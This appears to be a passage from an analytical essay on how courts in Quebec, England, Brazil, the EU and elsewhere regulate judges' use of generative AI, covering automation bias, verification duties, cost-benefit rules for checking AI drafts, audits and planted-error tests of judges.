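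The English rules are looser than Quebec's, both for uses that test a judge's conclusion and for uses that don't. A judge could ask for the opposing argument, because answering an objection doesn't displace the judge's reasoning. But a judge could also decide for the company, have an approved tool write the explanation and sign it after some edits. It is unclear whether that displaces the judge's reasoning, since the judge could honestly say that the result was theirs and that they agreed with every sentence.

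In 2023 Birss became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. Legal Cheek quotes him as saying that he took full personal responsibility, already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. Being able to recognise an acceptable answer is a good safeguard for a passage the judge could have written unaided, but a weaker one for a disputed finding of fact, because a judge can find an argument acceptable without noticing what it leaves out.

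The most relevant step for this problem is at the back of the Quebec document. Annex A is a self-assessment in eight steps, and step 7 asks three things of the judge:

1. Did I formulate my own analysis before consulting the tool?
2. Did I avoid using the generated content as the starting point for my analysis or reasons?
3. Did I keep a trace of my earlier thinking?

Under this procedure, the judge decides first and makes a written record, and a judge who can't answer yes should not use the tool. However, the chief judges made this test of the judge's thinking expressly optional. The annex is not binding, and judges may adapt or ignore it and still comply with the guidelines.

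### Who would notice a breach?

The losing party would notice an invented case, as happened in the ARIHQ arbitration, but hardly anyone would notice if a judge asked a chatbot to assess a witness and wrote up the answer with real citations. The ban is therefore easiest to enforce against careless judges, who are not necessarily the ones who rely on AI most.

The ARIHQ judgment also shows that the law can treat a false citation more strictly than a weak conclusion. Sheehan explained that a court can't annul an award because its reasoning is wrong or unreasonable. If the arbitrator had let a model write the same reasons with genuine references, the care provider would have had much weaker grounds to challenge the award. By contrast, an appeals court can correct faulty reasoning in a court ruling. But the appeal judges see the error and not how it came about, so they can reverse the ruling without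 learning that anyone broke the AI rules.

Neither judiciary has an obvious way to check how attentively its judges use AI. The Quebec guidelines are recommendations and include no monitoring or penalties, despite the firm wording of "must not be used". In England, HMCTS's *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) reports that the courts service tests and monitors every AI tool before and after introducing it. Judges can still use a well-monitored tool inattentively, and the guidance does not generally oblige them to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

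Software can enforce part of a ban. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Quebec Superior Court gave 22 volunteer judges nine specialised AI assistants. As its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes, the court set the assistants to refuse requests for draft judgments, help with a decision, interpretation of legal texts and summaries of long documents. The project team acknowledged that a determined user could get round these instructions. Even so, judges see a refusal when they ask for prohibited help, whereas they may not be looking at a PDF on the court's website at that point.

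The same court's leaders then signed guidelines stating that no authorised institutional tool was available. A judge who wants AI help today has to use an outside product, which will draft a ruling if asked and leaves the court with no record of its use. Quebec's written limit, which replaced a technical one covering 22 judges, applies to all judges but depends on their honesty.

### Procedure or blame?

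The English statement's phrase "review and verify" does not describe a procedure, because the statement doesn't specify what the judge should compare with what, when to do it or how to know that the check is complete. A judge who reads a draft for four minutes, finds nothing odd and approves it has arguably reviewed and verified it. The statement does establish who is responsible if the draft is wrong.

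The guidance comes closer, because reading the underlying documents is a definite task, but it doesn't specify which documents. If it means the whole record, the judge in the forklift case has to read 1,800 pages, and an AI summary saves little time. If it means only the documents the summary cites, the judge won't read page 1,140. A busy judge will be tempted to choose the interpretation that requires less reading.

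Quebec's wording is more precise. Judges there must independently verify generated content against their notes, the recording, the transcript, the source document or the original decision. This would catch a misquotation or an invented case but, like Learned Hand's links, would not catch an omission.

The Quebec pilot gives a rough idea of how judges understand such a duty. They had to verify everything the assistants produced, and every session opened with a reminder. In the final survey of 19 judges, nine agreed that the answers needed significant verification before use, six were neutral and four disagreed. The duty evidently didn't convince every judge that much verification was needed, though some of the four who disagreed may have used the assistants only for translation or simple edits, which are quick to check.

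The court also recorded fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions and its tests, and called the problem marginal. That count includes only the ones somebody noticed. When the court tested its citation assistant with ten questions, it found an invented author's first name, an error few judges would spot in ordinary use. The pilot had no control group and did not measure whether judges caught planted mistakes, so it can't show how well the duty worked.

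Holding judges responsible for AI errors still gives them a reason to be careful. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who were offered pay and given immediate feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers. But judges are blamed only for errors that someone notices. Suppose losing parties notice nine in ten invented cases but only one in ten documents the draft omitted. A judge who has half an hour to check a draft and wants to protect their reputation will spend that time on the citations.

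A court could turn the duty into a procedure without making it much longer. For each disputed finding, the judge would write down a provisional view before opening the AI output, and afterwards note the strongest evidence against the final view, with its page number. Quebec has already written the first part into step 7 of the annex. England's steering group could require approved tools to prompt judges for both, and because no other tools are allowed, judges could not legitimately avoid the prompts.

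### What Europe and Brazil add

The European Union's AI Act puts part of the duty on the developer. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) notes that the Act classes AI for the justice system as high-risk. The category covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but not purely administrative tasks such as anonymising judgments. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

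Article 14 is unusual in naming the psychological problem. But people can be aware of a bias and still be swayed by it, and a developer might try to comply by displaying a notice much like the Wisconsin warning. A stricter reading would require the developer to show that users catch the system's errors. The duty also depends on what the provider intends the system for, so it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that a judge uses privately.

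Brazil's National Council of Justice took another approach in Resolution 615, adopted in March 2025. Judges may use generative AI as an aid, including for drafting, but must guide it, review its output and remain fully responsible. They may choose whether to mention AI in a ruling, but if AI helped draft it, the court's internal system must automatically record that for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

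Neither Quebec nor the English guidance requires that record. It would let an auditor sample AI-assisted rulings and check whether the judges ignored any evidence, though it can't show whether a judge thought about the case. In the Brazilian survey, 97.1% of judges who use AI said they always review its output. If the record also showed when the draft appeared and when the judge signed it, the council could check how many of those reviews took only a few minutes. It would still miss anything a judge pasted in from an outside chatbot.

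### A ban on AI reasons, or supervised use?

A ban on AI drafting keeps judges testing their conclusions by writing out their reasons, and later review can't fully replace that test. Liu's experiments with Chinese judges suggest that writing reasons before deciding reduces bias, and that delegating the writing can increase bias. A ban is also easier to follow in good faith. Judges know whether they wrote a paragraph themselves, but they have no clear way to tell whether they reviewed a draft enough, and a tired judge will tend to assume so. This matters a great deal because outsiders can rarely check whether a judge has followed either rule.

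Suttle's research with David Lillis adds another reason. They had language models argue both sides of real appeals that had divided the judges, randomly assigned stronger and weaker models to each side, and asked other models to decide. They repeated this 24,000 times. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model judged.

If only the merits mattered, the stronger advocate would win about half the time, because sides were assigned at random. If instead the stronger advocate always wins a share *p* of cases and the merits settle the rest, its win rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. A win rate of 63% then implies that advocacy decided about 26% of cases, and 90% implies 80%. An AI draft could therefore favour whichever side had the better lawyer, even if every citation in it were genuine. These were close cases, though, and Suttle stresses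 that nobody knows whether human judges are any less persuadable.

In the press release on the guidelines, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026), the four chief judges go further and declare that generative AI can't perform any part of the act of judging. For many people that is a sufficient reason. A losing party may accept a mistake by an accountable person more readily than a correct answer from a machine, however accurate the machine is.

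The case for supervised use starts with the Quebec Superior Court's finding, before its pilot, that several of its judges were already using ChatGPT and similar products on their own. A ban that doesn't stop judges from using these products makes them less likely to ask for training or admit a mistake. If the court supplies a tool, it can block some requests, record others, test the tool on old cases and withdraw it if it fails. Delay also harms the parties, so taking longer to decide cases is justified only if the decisions improve.

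Where courts allow supervised use of AI, judges can also have it argue against their first view. Quebec's ban prevents this, which is its weakest point, because an opposing argument gives the judge more reasoning to do. A better rule would bar AI from writing the reasons for a disputed finding, but allow it to criticize the reasons a judge has written and to draft the procedural history under supervision. The English judiciary could adopt this rule now for its approved tools, but Quebec would first need to give its judges a tool secure enough to read the case file.

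## Time saved in retrieval and time spent on checking

Judges need time to supervise AI, and that time will most likely come from the time AI saves them in finding information. A court therefore needs to know how much time AI saves, how much of it checking would take up, and which drafts are worth checking.

### How much time AI saves

Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas who has AI prepare his timelines, tried Merlin, an AI document-search product for lawyers, on a dispute over a state election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. In *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025), he reports that Merlin let his chambers find exhibits and testimony quickly. The court's own filing system relies on keywords and cannot search many scanned documents.

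Merlin also summarised the testimony on curbside voting within seconds. By the usual estimate, an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarises about 25 pages an hour, and Rodriguez's staff were much slower. Even at that rate, 5,000 pages would take 200 hours. Rodriguez gives no total for his chambers, and his staff might never have summarised every page by hand, so the 200 hours isn't a measured saving.

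The AI summary also differed from an intern's. The intern, working from one witness's testimony, reported that curbside voting could take 45 minutes or more. Merlin's summary drew on several witnesses and described the procedure as being as secure as voting inside, but it omitted the wait, which could matter a great deal in a voting-rights case. Rodriguez used the summary as a starting point, and his chambers clicked through to the transcript where the summary seemed shallow. The time spent on those checks reduces the time saved.

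In Wu's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), Rodriguez estimates that a clerk would take 30 minutes to an hour to prepare a chronology for an ordinary hearing. This is one judge's impression, and it excludes the time he spends reviewing the AI version. It also suggests that clerks were already reading selectively. At 25 pages an hour, summarising the 1,800-page forklift record would take 72 hours, so a clerk who finishes a chronology in one hour could miss page 1,140 too.

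Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, measured the time saved in an experiment. They had 206 law students read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer detailed questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw AI highlighting, some saw both and some saw neither. The highlighting shaded words more darkly the more they had influenced the model's summary.

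Students with highlighting alone took 941 seconds on average, compared with 1,338 without AI, a saving of about 30%. The summary alone saved no significant time. Students with both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone. Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% with both to 87.7% with the summary alone, and the differences were not significant. But the test for equal accuracy could rule out only gaps of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller loss remains possible.

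The summary probably failed to save time because one sentence can't answer detailed questions, so students still had to search the complaint. Highlighting helped them while they read, which is encouraging for courts because a judge who reads faster with highlighting still reads the source. But the researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had both rated the AI summary good enough to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100, so no student had to catch a bad summary.

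*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that included AI mistakes. It used debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. A court can rule for the creditor by default in such cases only if the court papers meet a list of legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students real case files averaging about 55 pages. In half of the reviews, the students used an AI tool that recommended an answer on each requirement and cited the passage it relied on.

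With the tool, students were 25.9% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement. They caught most of the tool's wrong recommendations but accepted some. The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. These requirements have fairly definite answers, unlike the question of whether a jury could disbelieve the forklift driver's manager.

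### A rule for when to check

A check can cost time and also turn right rulings into wrong ones. To compare these costs with the benefit, let

- *p* be the share of drafts that are wrong;
- *d* be the share of wrong drafts that the check corrects;
- *f* be the share of right drafts that it spoils;
- *H* be the harm of one wrong ruling, in minutes;
- *c* be the length of the check, in minutes.

The check is worth its time when

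[*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *H* > *c*.

The term in brackets is the average number of additional correct rulings per draft checked. It restates the earlier inequality using different letters, and *c* now means minutes instead of the share of wrong drafts corrected.

*H* is the amount of work a court would accept to avoid one wrong ruling. Part of it is actual work, such as the hours an appeal and a new hearing take. The rest is a value judgment about the harm to the parties. In focus groups with 12 British judges, reported in *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025), one judge contrasted a £500 dispute over a used car with sending somebody to prison. *H* might be an hour or two in the first case and thousands of hours in the second.

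For the check in the earlier example of 100 drafts, the bracket is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.03. That check isn't worthwhile at any value of *H*, even if it takes no time, and higher stakes make it worse. A court would have to improve the check first. If it spoiled 2% of good drafts instead of 10%, the bracket would be 0.042, and a five-minute check would be worthwhile whenever *H* was more than about two hours.

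The Los Angeles experiment provides real values for the bracket. In this experiment, the "draft" is the judgment the creditor requests, and the check is the student's review. Worledge and colleagues separated defects that should lead the court to refuse the request, reduce the amount, or require amended papers.

| Defect should lead to | *p* | *d* and *f* without AI | Bracket | *d* and *f* with AI | Bracket |
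|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5.4% | 73%, 18% | −0.131 | 82%, 9% | −0.041 |
| Smaller judgment | 8.8% | 61%, 7% | −0.010 | 94%, 9% | about 0 |
| Amended papers | 21.6% | 86%, 31% | −0.058 | 89%, 18% | +0.051 |

Without AI, the bracket is negative for every kind of defect. If all errors were equally bad, the court would do better to grant every request than to rely on these reviewers. AI improved the review mainly by reducing false alarms. The figures for refusals come from only 11 reviews of defective cases, so catching one more or one fewer would change *d* by nine points.

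But a wrongful judgment can take part of a person's wages, whereas a creditor who is wrongly refused can presumably point to the evidence and ask again. The rule needs two harms in such cases. If *H* is the harm of letting a wrong draft through and *G* the harm of spoiling a right one, the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* > *c*.

Even ignoring the time it takes, a review for refusals without AI helps only if a wrongful judgment is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With AI, the review helps if a wrongful judgment is more than about twice as bad. Many people would accept the lower ratio more readily, so an AI tool can make a human check worth doing as well as faster.

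### Five minutes per case

Before the trial run by Mehmood and colleagues, the Pakistani judges they surveyed spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, and decided 115 cases a month. They therefore spent about 70 hours a month on this work, or 37 minutes per case. A five-minute check on every case would take about 14% of this time.

Comparing that 14% directly with the trial's 6.3% increase in closed cases would not show whether the check takes more time than AI saves. The 14% is a share of research and writing time, whereas closing a case also takes hearings and administration. For a judge who worked 40 hours a week, the same check would take about 5.5% of all working time. The 6.3% is an estimate for a whole district in which about a fifth of the judges had received early access and training, so it spreads their gain over colleagues who had received neither.

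A fairer comparison uses the gain per trained judge. Mehmood and colleagues estimate this gain at 38.5 additional cases a month, an increase of about a third, which is hard to believe for the reasons given earlier. If the estimate were correct and research hours stayed the same, the time per case would fall from 37 minutes to about 27. A five-minute check would then use a little over half of the nine minutes saved.

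The table compares a five-minute check with each saving. The Los Angeles figure is the saving per requirement multiplied by the seven requirements.

| Work | Time saved | Share that a five-minute check uses |
|---|---|---|
| Chronology for a hearing, Rodriguez's estimate | 30–60 minutes | 8–17% |
| Pakistani case, if the gain per judge is real | 9 minutes | 54% |
| One complaint with highlighting | 2.2 minutes | More than twice the saving |
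| One default judgment with AI | 1.5 minutes | More than three times the saving |

A check therefore fits easily into the time saved on a long record, but not into the time saved on a short file. In the first row, AI saves the clerk's time, while the check takes the judge's time, which is usually scarcer.

The time saved in retrieval may not be available for checking. Trained judges in Pakistan did not report spending significantly less time on legal research than the comparison group. If AI did make them faster, they may have used the time to close more cases. A court that wants some of the saved time for checking would have to reserve it before the caseload expands.

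A check can be worthwhile even if it takes more time than AI saves. Research attorneys in Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes on each default judgment request. The research assistants who audited 188 granted requests spent 14.1 minutes on each and found that the court should have refused 4%. Suppose the court spent ten more minutes per request, and this caught every such defect without introducing new errors. The court would spend 250 extra minutes for each wrongful judgment it prevented, so the longer review would be worthwhile if preventing one justified more than that. With 30,000 requests a year, the extra review would take 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half full-time lawyers, and prevent about 1,200 wrongful judgments. Real reviewers would miss some defects and raise false alarms, but even half that benefit would justify the time.

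### Every case, random cases or hard cases

A court can also save time by checking fewer drafts. Suppose that 20 of the 100 drafts in the earlier example concern hard cases, and eight of the ten wrong drafts are among those 20. The court uses the same check, which corrects 60% of wrong drafts and makes 10% of right ones wrong, and each check takes five minutes.

| Drafts checked | Corrected | Spoiled | Correct rulings | Minutes |
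|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| All 100 | 6 | 9 | 87 | 500 |
| 20 at random | 1.2 | 1.8 | 89.4 | 100 |
| The 20 hard ones | 4.8 | 1.2 | 93.6 | 100 |

The check helps if judges reserve it for hard cases but does harm if they use it on every case. The bracket is positive when *p* is greater than *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), which here is 14%, so the court needs a way to identify the kinds of cases in which drafts are wrong more than about one time in seven.

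Checking everything may also make people worse at finding errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when half did. When targets were rare, they also searched faster and raised fewer false alarms. If judges behave similarly, a check on every draft would have a lower *d* and *f* than the same check on hard cases, but nobody knows which would fall more.

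The hard cases are difficult to identify. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes software that always shows its prediction but adds a yellow flag when the model is uncertain. The design depends on the model's uncertainty being well calibrated, meaning that the model is wrong more often when it is less certain. Like the selective checkpoints discussed earlier, it would miss mistakes the model makes with confidence, and the judge might take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

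Software can also withhold doubtful advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who made treatment decisions from written descriptions of hospital patients. For conditions where the AI was likely to mislead them, clinicians without AI made 62% of decisions correctly, compared with 50% for those who saw its predictions. For a second group, the software hid those predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician, which restored some of the lost accuracy.

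Clinicians who saw a message that the AI had withheld its prediction left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians who had no AI. They had all confirmed that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was healthy, but some may still have read it that way. A judge could make the same mistake if a tool summarised four disputed issues and left out a fifth. The tool should therefore display a specific question about the fifth issue.

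The researchers also had an advantage that a court would lack, because they used the patients' known diagnoses to choose what to hide and so caught every wrong prediction. A court could instead flag drafts by features of the case, such as a finding that depends on one witness or an exhibit from the losing side that the draft never mentions. These features don't depend on the model's confidence, and a clerk can verify them.

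Random checks are a poor way to correct errors, as the table shows, but they are the only reliable way to learn whether the flags work. If a court examines 50 unflagged drafts and finds ten wrong, its flags are missing far too many errors. It can reasonably check most of the flagged drafts to improve the rulings, and use a small random sample of unflagged drafts to learn how to flag errors better.

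### When courts count closed cases

A judge may skip a worthwhile check because it takes the judge's time but benefits other people. In a court that assesses judges by the number of cases they close, five minutes of checking delays the next closed case, and a wrong ruling counts as much as a right one unless a higher court sends it back.

Checking a hard draft in the last example produces 0.18 additional correct rulings on average. If the harm *H* is 120 minutes, the check is worth about 22 minutes to the public and takes five. But if the judge bears only a tenth of that harm, through embarrassment or extra work after an appeal, the check is worth only about two minutes to the judge. A judge under pressure to meet a target would rationally skip it, even after sincerely promising to review every draft.

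A count of closed cases can conceal errors. Of 92 requests for default judgment that Worledge and colleagues sampled in Los Angeles, six had defects that should have led the court to refuse them, but it granted all 92. Appeals are unlikely to reveal many of these errors, because only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond.

Government agencies face this pressure too. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* draws on interviews at three American agencies that decide benefits or immigration cases in bulk, and describes years of "fits and starts" in managing the trade-off between quantity and quality. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that pending requests for a second review of veterans' claims have doubled since President Trump took office. Some of that rise could be due to a larger number of decisions, so a court needs to measure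 errors directly.

### Audits that judges can't ignore

One remedy is to audit a random sample of rulings, but a badly designed audit can also make performance look better than it is. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a US agency whose judges decide disputes over veterans' benefits, selected 5–10% of draft opinions at random for review by full-time lawyers. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied the programme in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, using almost 600,000 cases. When reviewers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it.

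This check was random, independent and early enough to change the result, but Ho and Marcus conclude in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that it gave the board no incentive to improve. According to a Stanford news release republished by Medical Xpress (2019), the board claimed 94% accuracy while raising its output to 85,000 cases a year. David Ames, a co-author of the study, called the accuracy figure "an essentially arbitrary number".

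The board had asked the same programme to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions sent back on appeal. These goals can conflict, because an agency that defines errors and publishes its own accuracy score has a reason to define them narrowly. GAO, the US government's audit office, later found that the board still checked a monthly sample for errors it had defined itself and had not fully assessed the causes of the common ones.

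A court should therefore have people outside its management define what counts as an error and publish the results next to the number of closed cases. For AI-assisted rulings, the auditor should read the record first, write down the losing side's best evidence, and then check whether the ruling deals with it. An auditor who starts with the ruling may miss the email of 24 March for the same reason as the judge. Auditing 5% of a Pakistani judge's cases for an hour each would take about six hours a month, compared with nearly ten for a five-minute check of every case.

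An audit also needs consequences. Suppose auditors examine one ruling in twenty and catch every error in it. For the judge in the last example, who bears a tenth of the harm, the five-minute check becomes worthwhile only if a finding of error is as bad for the judge as losing about five hours. Having to reopen the case might be enough, but a memorandum pointing out the error probably wouldn't be. The court could instead lower the judge's target to allow for the time spent on checks, which would remove the reason to skip them without punishing anybody.

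### Planting errors to see who catches them

A random audit reveals little about rare errors unless the sample is large. Airports have a similar problem because weapons in luggage are rare. As *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains, many countries require software that adds a fictional gun or explosive to some X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must take more training.

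A court could do the same with drafts in closed or simulated cases. The software would remove the email of 24 March from a sound draft, put the draft in the judge's queue, and reveal the omission after the judge approved or rejected the draft. The court should not plant errors in live cases, because a software failure could cause a flawed test draft to be issued as a real ruling. As in the trial suggested for Schlegel's workflow, the court should mix in sound drafts so that it can measure both *d* and *f*.

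Omissions should make up a large share of the tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. If a court tested its judges only with fake citations, they could score very well without the court learning whether they would catch the mistake that matters in the forklift case.

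The tests also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that screeners recognise some planted images as artificial. Judges could learn to recognise test drafts too, for instance from an unfamiliar lawyer or a hearing date that has already passed. They would then be careful with the tests without becoming more careful with their other work.

The scores would be more useful for evaluating a procedure than for ranking judges. If one draft in 50 were a test, a judge with 115 cases a month would see about 28 tests a year. A judge who caught half of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Twenty judges together would see about 550 tests, which would narrow the range to roughly 46–54%. That is precise enough to show whether a new checkpoint has raised the catch rate from 50% to 65%, and whether the improvement lasts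 a year.
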